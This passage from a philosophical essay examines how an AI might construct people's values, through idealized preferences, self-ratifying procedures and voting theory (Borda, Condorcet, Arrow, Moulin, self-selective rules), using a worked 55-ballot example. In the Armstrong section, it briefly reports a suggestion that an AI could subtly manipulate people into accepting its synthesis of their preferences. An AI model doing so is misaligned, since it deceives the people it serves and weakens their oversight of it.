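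Enoch disagreed with Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, which again starts by observing that philosophers who think our responses determine what is valuable rarely count all of them. But Sobel has given a reason to favour informed desires over uninformed ones, and someone could accept it without any view about which desires ought to prevail.

### What a perfect forecast leaves open

Sobel takes the idea of a perfect forecast from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. In such a forecast, a person foresees, both emotionally and intellectually, what it would be like to get each thing she might choose. Even a perfect forecast would not settle several of the choices on which procedures differ.

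The ice cream test corrects for order effects by varying the order, but this doesn't help the altruist with her novel and her memoir. Toothpaste hides what the ice cream is like, and varying the order lets the taster find out with a clean palate. If we vary the order of the books, half the trials will end with an egoist and half with an altruist. There is no obvious equivalent of rinsing her mouth, because the first book changes what she cares about. That change could be a distortion, like the effect of the toothpaste, or an improvement, like an expert taster's training. We can't tell which without a view about what counts as an improvement in someone's values, and the tasting test doesn't supply one.

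Sobel helped to raise a related problem in the 1990s. Nobody can perfectly forecast all the first kisses available to her, because after experiencing a few she is no longer someone who has never kissed anyone. *How to be a Subjectivist* (Sobel 2017) describes how some subjectivists try to avoid this problem. They assess each possible life separately, by how many of the desires in it are satisfied and how strong those desires are, rather than asking one person to appreciate many lives at once and say which she prefers.

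These methods can give different results. Suppose a hermit's life would satisfy nearly all of someone's few desires, while a politician's life would satisfy half of a much larger set of more intense desires. Assessing the lives separately might favour the hermit's, depending on the formula, but someone who fully appreciated both might prefer the politician's. As Sobel says, defenders of both methods want the relevant attitudes to be accurately informed, so accuracy gives no reason to choose one method over the other.

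The woman choosing between two jobs gets more help from a perfect forecast. If she knew exactly what each job would be like, she might prefer one, and nobody would have to decide whether to add up her scores for achievement and friendship or go by the lower one. This is an advantage of asking the informed person over applying a formula to her values. But she could also foresee both jobs in complete detail and remain torn, or keep changing her mind, and then the formula would still matter.

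Harriet, who wants her co-worker to fail and wishes she didn't, may already know exactly what the failure would be like and want it for that reason. Her wish to be rid of the desire may be just as well informed. So requiring accuracy doesn't answer Carlsmith's question about why the wish should have special authority. Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem*, which Sobel cites, raises a similar question against theories that base reasons on desires. Requiring accuracy also doesn't settle whether the woman whose brother stole from her should become more dispassionate or more empathetic, because she already knew all the facts.

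In his later paper, Sobel adds that a suitable idealization must be procedural, meaning that it shouldn't directly rule out any option as something a person might value. He sees that this isn't enough, because it would allow a procedure that counted only what people want on Tuesdays, while wearing a hat, or while on heroin. He rejects such procedures as arbitrary because they don't plausibly reveal what the person really cares about.

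This gives a procedure a purpose that doesn't favour any particular result, and it is a good reason to ignore hats. But it works best if people already have genuine concerns for a procedure to reveal, and in that case value construction starts to look like Rawls's trial again. Someone who agrees with Steiner may think there is no further fact about whether the sadism or the wish is what Harriet really cares about. They can still reject the Tuesday procedure, since no sensible reading of Harriet would make her values depend on the day of the week. But they can't use Sobel's test to decide what to do about the sadism.

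Sobel thinks subjectivism is most plausible in matters of mere taste, and acknowledges that other cases are harder for it, such as someone who wants only to count blades of grass, or someone who doesn't care about his own future agony even after ideal deliberation. He says subjectivists must either show that their view gives the intuitive results in such cases or explain why our intuitions about them are less reliable than we thought. So even he allows judgments about results to count, at least initially, against a theory based on a procedure. In another later paper, Sobel defends what he calls the Modest Claim, that favourable attitudes ground reasons in matters of taste, whether or not they do so elsewhere.

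The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that critics and defenders of idealization have both overlooked that it can play very different roles in a subjectivist theory. The cases here support him. Telling someone that his glass contains petrol differs from deciding which of Harriet's attitudes should prevail, and a good reason for doing the first may not help us decide how to do the second.

### One flavour for everyone

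Suppose the five options on the 55 ballots are flavours of ice cream, and a shop can stock only one. Everyone has tasted all five under perfect conditions, so the rankings are as well informed as they could be. The Borda count and pairwise majority still pick different winners. More tasting won't change that, because nobody is mistaken about what any flavour is like.

Sobel never claimed that it would. His reply to Enoch covers only what is good for one person, and in a later paper he says that people's attitudes are not a plausible basis for morality. Better information might remove some disagreements before anyone votes, but his reason for wanting it doesn't favour one way of combining the remaining rankings over another.

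In *Fittingness and Idealization*, Kauppinen notes this "limited scope" and proposes a broader reason to idealize, based on David Hume and Adam Smith. When people act on their immediate reactions, they get into what they themselves consider trouble. Kauppinen's examples include ill health, garish wallpaper, a broken marriage and a distrustful community. So people learn to correct their reactions, and the best standpoint for judging something is the one that most reliably avoids such trouble.

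Different problems need different corrections. Someone who keeps making choices she regrets needs more information and more coherent desires. Someone bored by her own taste can defer to experienced and unprejudiced critics. When people's goals conflict, Kauppinen tentatively recommends the standpoint of an informed, impartial and sympathetic spectator.

This answers Enoch, because it explains why we should correct people's attitudes, and does so without assuming values independent of those attitudes. Unlike Sobel's reply, it also applies to relations between people. But Kauppinen assesses standpoints by whether they help people avoid outcomes they don't want, which is a standard for results even though it comes from people's own attitudes. His escape from Enoch's dilemma therefore fits step 6. The standard applies to what happens when people generally rely on a standpoint, so it could support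 a particular verdict that looks bad on its own, much as Estlund's jailer should respect a mistaken verdict from a reliable court.

Kauppinen doesn't expect every problem to have a single best standpoint. In aesthetics, he allows that the same work may excite a young woman and annoy an old man even when both are ideal critics. Each has a standard suited to people like them. This does little harm because they can read different books, whereas the customers of the ice cream shop have to share one flavour.

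If the developer adopts the aim of avoiding conflict, she can now compare D and E. Nobody ranks E below third, whereas ten people rank D fourth, so E might cause less resentment. But 27 people would get their first or second choice with D, compared with 18 with E, so D might leave more people pleased. Which winner would cause less conflict depends on whether ten people who dislike the choice make more trouble than a larger number who are lukewarm about it. To find out, she would have to study how groups get along after each kind of result.

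## Choosing a rule by general requirements

A developer who relied on such a study would be choosing a rule by its effects. Voting theorists usually start instead from general requirements that a good rule should meet, which they call *axioms*, and work out which rules meet them for every possible set of ballots. Someone who uses this axiomatic method can settle on her requirements before she sees the 55 ballots and then accept the winner. If only one rule met a convincing list of requirements, she would have a reason to use it whatever she thought of D and E, and the argument that a procedure must be chosen by its results would fail.

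### Four requirements and five rules

Four requirements come up often when theorists compare voting rules:

- *No pairwise losers*: if an option loses to each of the others in a straight majority contest, the rule never elects it.
- *Condorcet consistency*: if an option beats each of the others in a straight majority contest, the rule elects it.
- *Monotonicity*: if an option wins, and someone then moves it up her ballot without reordering the others, it still wins.
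- *Participation*: nobody gets a result she likes less by voting than she would have got by staying away.

The ban on pairwise losers rules out plurality, because plurality elects A, which loses every pairwise vote. The other four rules never elect such an option. A runoff or a repeated elimination ends in a vote between two options, which a pairwise loser would lose. An option's Borda score equals the total of its votes in all its pairwise contests. With 55 voters, a pairwise loser gets at most 27 votes in each of its four contests, or at most 108 points. The average score is 110, so some other option must score higher.

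E beats every other option, so pairwise majority meets the requirement of Condorcet consistency here and the Borda count, which elects D, fails it. Changing the number of points for each place wouldn't solve this problem in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives an example from Condorcet with 81 voters and three options, in which A beats B by 41 to 40 and beats C easily. But A has 31 first places and 39 second places, while B has 39 first places and 31 second places. A points system could elect A only by giving more points for second place than for first.

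*Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) includes monotonicity among the basic axioms. This is the seemingly obvious requirement that a winning option should not lose because some people rank it higher. Repeated elimination violates it in the 55-person election, where the rule elects C. Suppose that ten of the 18 people who rank the options A, D, E, C, B move C from fourth place to first. C now starts with 20 first choices and A with 8. E goes out first, as before, but A goes out next, and its eight ballots move to D, which overtakes B. B then goes out, all 16 of its ballots move to D, and D beats C by 33 to 22.

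The two-way runoff, which elects B, has the same fault. If nine of those 18 people move B from last place to first, A falls to nine first choices, C takes A's place in the runoff, and C beats B by 30 to 25. The runoff also violates participation. If the nine stay home instead, C again reaches the runoff and beats B, by 30 to 16. They all prefer C to B, so voting honestly gets them a worse result. Participation concerns one voter at a time, but if the nine drop out one by one, at least one of them must get a result she prefers by leaving. In other elections, repeated elimination violates participation too.

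Ties aside, the Borda count meets both of these requirements. Moving an option up a ballot adds to its score and takes points only from the options it passes. If a new ballot changes the winner, the new winner must have gained more points from that ballot than the old one did, so the new voter prefers the new winner to the old one.

Pairwise majority needs a supplement for elections without a pairwise winner. One supplement is Copeland's rule, which elects the option that wins the most pairwise contests, so it elects E here. Copeland's rule is monotonic but violates participation. Any other supplement would too, because Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that Condorcet consistency and participation are incompatible when there are at least four options and 25 voters.

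Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016), in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, found the exact number of voters at which the two requirements start to conflict when there are four options. They translated the question into a large logical formula and had a computer program look for a rule that satisfied it. The program constructed a rule that meets both requirements for up to 11 voters. It also proved that no such rule exists for 12 voters, and the proof is short enough for a person to check. A group of 55 people choosing among five options therefore can't have a rule that meets both requirements.

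| Rule | Winner here | Never elects a pairwise loser | Always elects a pairwise winner | Monotonic | Meets participation |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Plurality | A | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Two-way runoff | B | Yes | No | No | No |
| Repeated elimination | C | Yes | No | No | No |
| Borda count | D | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copeland's rule | E | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The Borda count meets every requirement on this list that plurality, the runoff or repeated elimination meets, and at least one more. A developer who cares only about these four requirements can therefore drop A, B and C, which leaves D and E again. Each of their rules meets three requirements, but counting them would settle the choice only if all the requirements were equally important.

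### Arrow's theorem and what it leaves open

She might hope that somebody will invent a better rule. Arrow's theorem limits that hope. Arrow considered rules that turn individual rankings into a single ranking for the group, possibly with ties, and proved that no such rule for three or more options meets all of these conditions:

- The rule gives a group ranking for every possible set of individual rankings.
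- If everyone ranks one option above another, so does the group.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preference between any two options always becomes the group's.
- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.

Theorists call the last condition *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. The Borda count violates it. D leads E by 136 points to 134. But if three of the twelve people who rank B first and E second swap those two, E leads D by 137 to 136, although nobody has changed how they rank D against E. Pairwise majority meets the condition but can produce a cycle, which isn't a ranking.

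Moulin's theorem leaves open the possibility that Condorcet consistency is too strong a requirement, but Arrow's conditions conflict even without it. Anyone who chooses a rule by general requirements therefore has to give up at least one that looked plausible. Some rules may still be better than others. A dictatorship meets Arrow's other three conditions, but nobody would choose it for that reason. Many theorists would give up independence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a very strong property that has attracted extensive criticism.

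Other theorems are more encouraging because they show that a list of requirements can single out one rule. For elections with two options, Kenneth May proved in 1952 that only majority rule treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, respects unanimity, and makes an option the sole winner if it was winning or tied and then gains support. For elections with more options, the most important such result for the choice between D and E uses a condition called *reinforcement*. Suppose two separate groups vote on the same options, and at least one option wins or ties for first in both. Reinforcement requires that only the options that won in both groups, and all of them, win when the groups combine their ballots. H. Peyton Young proved that if a rule satisfies reinforcement, treats voters alike and options alike, and meets a technical condition, it must be a scoring rule, which gives a fixed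 number of points for each place on a ballot. Further conditions narrow the scoring rules to the Borda count.

No Condorcet-consistent rule that treats voters and options alike can meet reinforcement, and a small addition to the 55 ballots shows why. Suppose five more people arrive with these rankings:

| Newcomer | Ranking, best to worst |
| :--- | :--- |
| 1 | D, E, A, B, C |
| 2 | E, A, B, C, D |
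| 3 | A, B, C, D, E |
| 4 | B, C, D, E, A |
| 5 | C, D, E, A, B |

Each option appears once in every place in the newcomers' rankings, so a rule that treats all people alike and all options alike must declare a five-way tie when applied to the newcomers alone. E wins among the original 55 and ties among the newcomers, so by reinforcement E should win overall. But four of the newcomers rank D above E, so E's 28 to 27 lead over D becomes a 31 to 29 loss. D now beats every other option, so pairwise majority elects D. The newcomers add ten points to every option's Borda score, so the Borda count elects D both with and without them.

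The mathematician Donald Saari considers this kind of case a strong argument for the Borda count. In his view, people whose rankings form a perfect cycle cancel each other out, so adding them shouldn't change the winner. He removes 33 such voters from Condorcet's example of 81, and B beats A by 28 to 20 among the rest. A defender of pairwise majority can reply that the five newcomers do favor D over E, by four to one. Both sides can appeal to a general requirement without mentioning what D and E are.

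Which rule the requirements select also depends on what voters may write on their ballots. Robert Goodin and Christian List proved that if each person can name only one option, plurality is the only rule that meets conditions like May's, even with many options. The case against plurality relies on information that plurality ballots don't collect, since first choices alone don't show that 37 people rank A last.

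### Twenty-two experts choose a rule

Voting theorists know these results well, so their own choice of rule is interesting. Laslier (2011), in *And the loser is... Plurality Voting*, reports that specialists at the end of a workshop in Normandy in the summer of 2010 voted on which rule their town should use to elect its mayor. Participants listed 18 candidate rules, and 22 people voted. They used *approval voting*, in which each voter approves as many candidates as she likes and the candidate with the most approvals wins. William Zwicker suggested this method as a "conversational grenade" because the discussion was stuck, and was surprised when nobody objected.

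Approval voting won under its own procedure, with 15 approvals. Whether that counts in its favour is a separate question. Repeated elimination came second with 10, followed by two Condorcet-consistent rules, Copeland's with 9 and Kemeny's with 8. The two-way runoff got 6, the Borda count got 4, and nine other rules got between one and six. Plurality and two technical variants of pairwise majority got none.

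The vote was improvised, and some participants later said they couldn't remember exactly how they had voted. Some had a large electorate in mind and others a city council. Plurality's lack of approvals also doesn't mean everyone thought it was the worst rule. Dan Felsenthal, who published his full ranking of the 18 rules, put plurality 14th and approval voting 16th.

Still, the theorists didn't choose by counting the requirements each rule met. Repeated elimination meets only one of the four in the table, yet it got more than twice as many approvals as the Borda count, which meets three. Vincent Merlin approved repeated elimination partly because it is easy to explain, hard to manipulate and never elects a pairwise loser. He considered plurality the worst rule on the list because it can elect such a loser. He also approved approval voting, although he noted that it could do the same if everybody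 approved only their first choice. On the 55 ballots, approval voting would elect A if everyone approved one option, D if they approved two and E if they approved three.

Felsenthal came closest to applying the axiomatic method strictly. He ranked every Condorcet-consistent rule above every other rule, then sorted the rules within each group by whether they could have other serious failures, such as violating monotonicity. Laslier rejects Condorcet consistency as a principle. His favourite was range voting, in which people score each candidate and the highest total wins. Felsenthal ranked range voting last. Both had the same theorems available but disagreed about which requirements mattered.

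### Are axioms verdicts about results?

If the participants chose their axioms by looking at results, the axiomatic method only delays the problem it was supposed to solve, and there is a good case that people do choose axioms this way. "Never elect a pairwise loser" implies a verdict on every set of ballots that contains such a loser, including the verdict that A shouldn't win the 55-person election. Anyone who accepts the axiom has accepted all these verdicts, whether or not she has thought about them.

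Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2018) make a related point in *What Are Axiomatizations Good For?*, mainly about theories of individual choice. A theorem that derives a decision rule from axioms shows that the two are equivalent, so they have the same content. In their view, the axioms are useful because they persuade. Someone who finds it strange to maximise a function may readily accept a few simple conditions that turn out to require it. They think axioms in social choice are valuable for a similar reason. On this account, May's four conditions describe majority rule more attractively but give no verdicts beyond those of majority rule itself.

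People also give up axioms after looking at examples. Laslier imagines that 49% of a population strongly prefer one option and 51% slightly prefer another. He thinks the 49% should prevail, so he rejects Condorcet consistency. Hannu Nurmi, another participant, says he no longer finds Condorcet consistency very convincing, and mentions Saari's results about adding a group of voters whose preferences together produce a complete tie.

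The method can also start from an outcome and look for requirements that support it. Boixel and Endriss (2020), in *Automated Justification of Collective Decisions via Constraint Solving*, take a set of ballots and a particular option, and ask whether choosing that option can be justified. For the 55 ballots, Condorcet consistency would justify E, and the conditions that single out the Borda count would justify D. A developer who already had a favourite could therefore find respectable axioms for it, unless she had committed to some in advance.

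If axioms only summarise verdicts, it might be more honest to collect the verdicts directly. Cailloux and Endriss, in *Eliciting a Suitable Voting Rule via Examples*, propose doing this, partly because a committee is unlikely to understand everything that follows from an axiom. They would show the committee two options, described only by the place each voter gives them, and ask which should rank higher. For example, two voters might both place one option second, while one of them places the other option first and the other voter places it third. Each answer rules out some voting rules, and the committee uses a provisional rule that elects every option that wins under at least one remaining rule.

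But this format also favors some rules over others. It can represent every scoring rule, including the Borda count, but Cailloux and Endriss prove that it can't in general represent a Condorcet-consistent rule. Whether an option wins every pairwise vote depends on how its rivals' places are spread across the ballots, so an option with the same places can win in one election and lose in another. A committee that answered these questions could end up with the Borda count but never with pairwise majority, whatever its members thought. The way their verdicts were collected would have biased the choice between the rules that elect D and E.

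The committee's verdicts also differ from ordinary outcome judgments because its members never learn what the options are. This is the best reason to deny that axioms are really outcome judgments. *Axiomatic Choice* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2025) classifies axioms by what we need to know to check them. Some, which it calls consequentialist, depend only on the outcome. An example is a requirement that the winner belong to a certain party. Others depend on both the ballots and the outcome, and still others depend only on the rule.

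None of the four requirements in the table is consequentialist. We can check whether a pairwise loser won a particular election from the ballots and the winner alone. But monotonicity and participation are properties of the rule, because we can't check them without knowing what it would have done with different ballots. For example, we object to D's victory over C in the altered election only because C would have won with less support.

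All four requirements are also compatible with *neutrality*, the condition that if two options swap places on every ballot, they swap places in the result. If A were a plan to end a cruel practice that 37 of the 55 people enjoy, the ban on pairwise losers would still exclude it, though someone who judged results by their content would probably choose it. This is a serious drawback if we want protection from terrible results, but it also shows that the ban doesn't depend on the options' content.

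Examples can still help people choose axioms without bringing in the content of the options, as long as they refer to the options only by letters. Our sympathy for Dowding's theologians depended on knowing that the drink was alcohol, so we can't learn much about voting rules from that example. Laslier's example of the 49% meets this condition, since it mentions only how strongly people feel. Monotonicity appeals to most people before they see any example, and the altered election only shows that repeated elimination violates it.

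Condorcet consistency and the ban on pairwise losers are tests of how well a result fits a given set of ballots. A developer who relies on them is judging results and needs a standard for that fit, so to that extent the six-step argument is right. But she doesn't need a view about which options are good, just as Sobel's taster doesn't need a designer with a favourite flavour. Her standard is closer to the responsiveness that Estlund found in supposedly fair procedures, but much more specific.

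She still has to weigh requirements that conflict. One approach is to ask how often a rule breaks each of them. William Gehrlein, who also took part in the workshop, argues that for any voting rule, people can invent a case where it does badly, so what matters is how likely such cases are. *What Voting Rules Actually Do* (2025) proposes a measure of this kind, an axiom violation rate, and suggests designing new rules to keep it low. With these rates, the developer would know how often pairwise majority penalises people for voting and how often the Borda count passes over a pairwise winner. She would still have to decide how many failures of one kind are as bad as one of the other.

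A developer who combines the rules still has to make this decision. Black's procedure elects the pairwise winner if there is one and otherwise uses the Borda count. The Borda count satisfies participation, but Black's procedure is Condorcet-consistent, so by Moulin's theorem it must violate participation. Abramowitz and Mattei prove more generally that a rule assembled from axioms can violate them.

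She may be able to decide by considering what each requirement is for. Participation matters most when people can stay away, because a rule that violates it gives some of them a reason to do so. If an AI reads everyone's attitudes without asking them to turn up, nobody can stay away, which would weaken the case for the Borda count. But participation is also justified because adding someone's views to the count shouldn't move the result away from those views, whether or not that person casts a ballot. Someone could weigh these two justifications without knowing whether D or E would benefit, though two careful people could weigh them differently and choose different winners.

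## Letting the people concerned choose the procedure

The developer could let the 55 people choose between the Borda count and pairwise majority. She wants to construct their values, so their views about method seem at least as relevant as hers. Similarly, a designer who doesn't know whether the altruist's reflection should include the novel could ask the altruist. If this worked, the designer would have a reason to prefer one procedure without judging the results herself, contrary to the six-step argument's claim that no such reason is available.

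Carlsmith considers two versions of this idea, in which the choice of procedure depends either on people's present attitudes or on the attitudes they would have after idealization. He finds serious problems with both.

### Asking people as they are

People may have no settled view about which procedure to use. The woman choosing between two jobs could be just as torn about whether to add up her scores or go by the lower one. Carlsmith compares asking such people to choose the procedure to telling a group that can't agree on a voting procedure to vote on it using the best procedure.

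Carlsmith doubts that everyone already has an implicit way of working out their values that an AI only needs to run. He imagines a man, Bob, whose preferred way of reflecting depends on the weather, what he had for breakfast and the order in which he has read certain books. Asking Bob which of these preferences best represents him may not help, because his answer could depend on the same factors.

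Suppose someone does have a clear view about method, namely that her values must be consistent. Her preferences conflict, so the procedure deletes some of them. Carlsmith asks why her preference for consistency should eliminate other preferences rather than be weighed against them. Harriet's wish to be rid of her sadism raised the same puzzle. A partial answer is that views about method address the designer's question directly, much as club members' views about voting rules are more relevant to choosing a rule than their views about the candidates. That is a good reason to consult such views, but it doesn't explain why they should override other preferences whenever the two conflict.

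This version also doesn't allow for mistakes about method. People often reject a way of reasoning after seeing where it leads. For example, a woman might endorse a certain way of reflecting, learn that it would make her stop caring about her family, and conclude that she was wrong to endorse it. That outcome judgment is reasonable, but if her present views about method were decisive, she would have to accept no longer caring about her family.

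It can be easier to see mistakes in other people's choice of procedure than in our own. One man might prefer a method that permanently fixes his beliefs before he has learned much, and another might be happy to stare at a hypnotic pattern of pixels. Anyone who objects that they wouldn't choose these methods if they thought about it more is appealing to their idealized attitudes rather than the ones they have.

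### Asking people as they would be

On the other version, the right idealization for someone is the one she would choose if she were idealized. If the way she is idealized before choosing must also be the one she would choose if she were idealized, the definition is circular, and a designer can avoid the circularity only by choosing an idealization to start with.

She might look for a self-ratifying procedure, meaning one whose result supports using that procedure. Carlsmith objects that such procedures are too easy to find. If the altruist reads the novel first, she becomes an egoist who is glad she read it, because she thinks it taught her what matters. If she reads the memoir first, she remains an altruist and is glad of that. Both procedures ratify themselves. Brainwashing that made her care only about paperclips could do the same, as long as it also made her remember the experience as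 a moment of insight. Passing this test is therefore very weak evidence for a procedure, though failing it might count against one.

The designer could add more checks. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of a person thinking for a thousand years, with another ten copies thinking for a thousand years about whether to endorse each step. But he asks why the designer shouldn't use a hundred copies, or a billion years. The process is supposed to determine what is valuable for this person, and wherever it stops, a longer one might have found a mistake.

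### Approving one small step at a time

In response to Carlsmith, the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested a series of small steps, with people at each step approving the next. The early steps would deal with obvious and urgent problems, such as the risk of extinction and some kinds of destructive conflict. Once people no longer had to fend off catastrophe, they would be better able to decide how to continue.

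Letting people choose the procedure improves on self-ratification because they give their approval before they are changed. Someone who has just been brainwashed may be delighted about it, but she would probably have refused if asked beforehand. Carlsmith agrees that the approach is reasonable.

Christiano thinks this approach quickly loses its value after a few steps, leaving hard questions about which idealizations are best. Even the simple steps involve value judgments, because a person has conflicting desires and each step may strengthen some of them at the expense of others. In a group, an early step can change who has power over the later ones.

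A series of approved steps can also lead to a result the person would never have approved. The altruist might agree to read one chapter of the novel, become slightly more selfish, agree to the next chapter, and finish the book as an egoist. To prevent this, the designer could show her the likely result at the start and let her refuse. This is a sensible safeguard, but it requires her to judge the result, and she can only judge results she understands.

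### Armstrong's fixed starting method

Armstrong's agenda avoids the circularity by fixing a starting method in advance. Besides ordinary meta-preferences, such as wishing to be more generous, he considers preferences about the synthesis itself. For example, a philosopher might want extra weight given to her higher-order preferences or to simple principles. Armstrong orders these preferences by level, so that each refers only to preferences below it. The AI combines those at the highest level by the standard method, a weighted sum. The result determines how it combines the next level down, and so on until it reaches the person's ordinary preferences.

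Suppose, with invented numbers, that Harriet's sadistic desire has a weight of 5 and her wish to be rid of it has a weight of 3. If the standard method subtracts one from the other, the desire survives with a weight of 2. But Harriet also wants the synthesis to count wishes about her own desires double, and this view has a weight of 6. Her two reservations about doubling have a weight of 2 each, so the weighted sum favours doubling by 6 to 4. Her wish to be rid of the sadistic desire then counts for 6, which is more than enough to cancel it.

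Harriet's views about method changed the result only because the starting method weighed them by strength. If it had simply counted them, her two reservations would have prevailed over her one stronger view, and some of the sadism would have remained. Armstrong uses the standard method at the top level even for preferences that explicitly reject it.

The designer also decides which mental events count as preferences, how to sort them into levels, and what to do about preferences that refer to themselves. A preference for penalising all simple meta-preferences is itself simple, so it would penalise itself, and a wish for a simple moral system could reinforce itself. Armstrong leaves the hardest of these cases unsolved. He also lets people's preferences affect how the synthesis works but not directly what its result looks like. For example, he allows "give simple preferences extra weight" but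 not "my utility function should be simple".

Armstrong says designers should either let a person's own views change the design or recognise that they are overriding them, which may be unavoidable because most people haven't thought deeply about how to synthesise preferences. In *Full toy model for preference learning*, he tried the procedure on a simple agent with contradictory preferences and came to suspect there was a cleaner way to combine partial preferences than the one in his agenda. An improvement like that would come from the designer, not the agent. A commenter on another of his posts, *a theory of human values*, thinks people will at some point have to hand control to a framework or reflection procedure that somebody has specified in advance.

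Many people will reject an AI's account of what they really want just because a machine is imposing it on them, which is especially awkward for the agenda. Armstrong compares this to a preference for rejecting whatever any synthesis produces. He suggests involving people in the construction so that they accept the result more readily. He also suggests that designers who are confident the result is fairly safe might want the AI to subtly manipulate people into accepting it. Acceptance gained by manipulation would be weak evidence that the procedure is a good one.

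### Using a voting rule to choose a voting rule

Economists have studied an exact version of self-ratification for groups. Suppose a group is about to choose an option with a voting rule and first applies that same rule to a list of voting rules. Members care only about which option wins, so anyone who prefers option D to option E also prefers a rule that elects D to one that elects E. Members are indifferent between rules that elect the same option, and we can break these ties either way. A rule is *self-selective* for a given list and set of ballots if it elects itself under at least one way of breaking the ties.

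On the 55 ballots, the five rules elect five different options, so people rank the rules in the same order as the options they elect. The 18 people who rank the options A, D, E, C, B put plurality first, then the Borda count, pairwise majority, repeated elimination and the runoff. When the rules are used to choose among themselves, each therefore elects itself, and the developer still has no way to choose between them. Koray and Slinko, in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions*, give a similar example with 19 voters and four rules.

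The answer changes if she shortens the list to the Borda count and pairwise majority. With only two candidates, the Borda count is a majority vote. Since 28 of the 55 people prefer E to D, the Borda count elects pairwise majority by 28 to 27. Pairwise majority also elects itself, and it would beat each of the other three rules head-to-head.

A rule is neutral if it treats all options alike, and *universally self-selective* if it elects itself for every possible set of strict rankings and every finite list of neutral rules that includes it. In *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorems*, Koray (2000) considered neutral rules that choose a single winner from any number of options and always elect an option that everyone ranks first. He proved that the universally self-selective rules of this kind are exactly the dictatorships. A dictatorship elects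 itself because no other rule can give the dictator anything she likes better than her favourite option.

The 55 ballots also help explain why other rules fail. A contest between a rule that elects D and a rule that elects E is the same as a contest between D and E with A, B and C removed. So a rule that always elects itself must keep the same winner when losing options drop out. The Borda count doesn't, because D wins when all five options are on the ballot but loses when only D and E remain. This requirement is close to the independence condition in Arrow's theorem, which also ruled out every rule except dictatorships.

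The long lists of rules in Koray's test don't make it harder to pass. *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* (2025) proves that a neutral rule passes exactly when it can beat every other neutral rule one at a time. The paper also gives two sets of five ballots on which the Borda count and plurality disagree. With one set, using the Borda count to choose between the two rules would select plurality, and with the other, using plurality would select the Borda count.

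Koray and Slinko object that the test makes a rule compete with rivals that no society would consider. They try excluding rules that can elect an option when everyone prefers some other option to it. With at least three voters, this hardly helps, because the only rules that pass are dictatorships and rules that elect the option one particular person likes least among those the restriction allows.

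Restricting the ballots is more promising. *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* shows that if the ballots always produce an option that beats each of the others in a pairwise vote, pairwise majority passes, and is the only rule that does so while treating all voters alike, treating all options alike and respecting unanimity. Nearly all the real political elections that researchers have checked have such a winner, so this result is a serious argument for the rule that elects E. Countries also tend to choose voting rules by voting between two options. New Zealand replaced its voting system in a 1993 referendum with 53.9% of the vote, and the United Kingdom kept its own in 2011 with 67.9%.

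A defender of the Borda count can reply that the test favours pairwise majority from the start, because the Borda count uses information about where people rank the other options, and a contest between two options leaves that information out.

A more general difficulty is that people who know all the ballots and care only about the winner will choose a rule according to whether they prefer D or E, not according to any view about method. Koray and Slinko mention an alternative by Houy, in which people judge rules on their merits and may object to dictatorship even when it would benefit them. The experts at the 2010 workshop were closer to this, since they were choosing a rule for future mayoral elections without knowing who would stand.

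### Rules that survive their own amendment procedure

People usually choose a constitution without knowing exactly which decisions it will govern. Barberà and Jackson (2004), in *Choosing How to Choose*, model societies in this position, where each voter has some probability of favouring a reform when one comes up. A constitution consists of a voting rule for ordinary decisions and possibly a different rule for changing the constitution. It is *self-stable* if the society, following the constitution's own rules, would not vote to change it.

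Suppose a council has five members who decide independently. Three are cautious and favour any given reform with a probability of 10%, while the other two are eager and favour it with a probability of 90%. A reform needs three votes, and so does a change to the rules. When a reform gets exactly three votes, the supporters are nearly always the two eager members and one cautious one, so each cautious member has about a two-in-three chance of being on the losing side. The three cautious members will therefore use their majority to replace majority rule with a requirement of four votes for reforms.

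If changing the rules took four votes, the cautious members couldn't do this, and majority rule would survive. But so would a rule requiring two votes for a reform, or one requiring four. A stricter amendment rule makes more constitutions stable without making any of them better.

*Choosing How to Choose* shows that a self-stable constitution always exists, but that for many societies none exists if the same rule must govern both ordinary decisions and changes to the rule itself. Barberà and Jackson call single-rule constitutions "dangerously simplistic". Their warning is useful to anyone designing an AI whose users can change how it combines their values. But it doesn't help the designer choose the initial amendment rule, and in the council that rule determined which constitutions could survive.

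Stability also depends on who already has power and what they want. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025) models a ruling group that can expand or shrink. If the rulers care only about dividing the spoils equally among themselves, the only groups that maintain themselves have one or two members. Two out of three rulers can expel the third and take half each, but neither member of a pair will agree to leave. If everyone instead wants correct decisions, and larger groups are more likely to reach them, only full democracy maintains itself, or, if the population is an even number, democracy with one person left out. Dictatorship and democracy can each pass this test in some circumstances, so passing it is weak evidence that a procedure is good.

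### Too many ideal selves

Voting has also been proposed for decisions within a single person. The philosopher A. Horne argued in 2022 that idealization gives each of us many ideal selves who are all fully informed and coherent but disagree about what we should do. Horne's example is Greenie, who wants health, enriching experiences and good relationships, and cares very strongly about protecting the environment. Her ideal selves include a marine biologist, a climate scientist, a green-tech investment banker and an eco-terrorist.

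Horne objects to choosing the ideal self who is most like Greenie as she is now, because likeness can be measured in many ways, such as by the number of desires the two share or by the strength of those desires. Besides, we idealize people because they are often mistaken about what they want, so it would be odd to favor the ideal self who has changed the least.

Horne next considers giving each ideal self a vote. Plurality voting could elect an option that would lose to every other option head-to-head, so Horne turns to the Borda count, which suits voters who can instantly rank everything. Horne is fairly confident that social choice theory can supply a workable rule. But if the ideal selves disagree as the 55 people do, the developer faces the original problem again when choosing the rule. The result may also depend on how the designer counts selves. If she simulates three slightly different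 climate scientists and one marine biologist, the climate scientists get three of the four votes.

Horne objects instead that an actual person could hardly ever work out the result of such a vote. Even someone who could might not be motivated by it, since the ideal selves who voted for the winning action could have had incompatible reasons.

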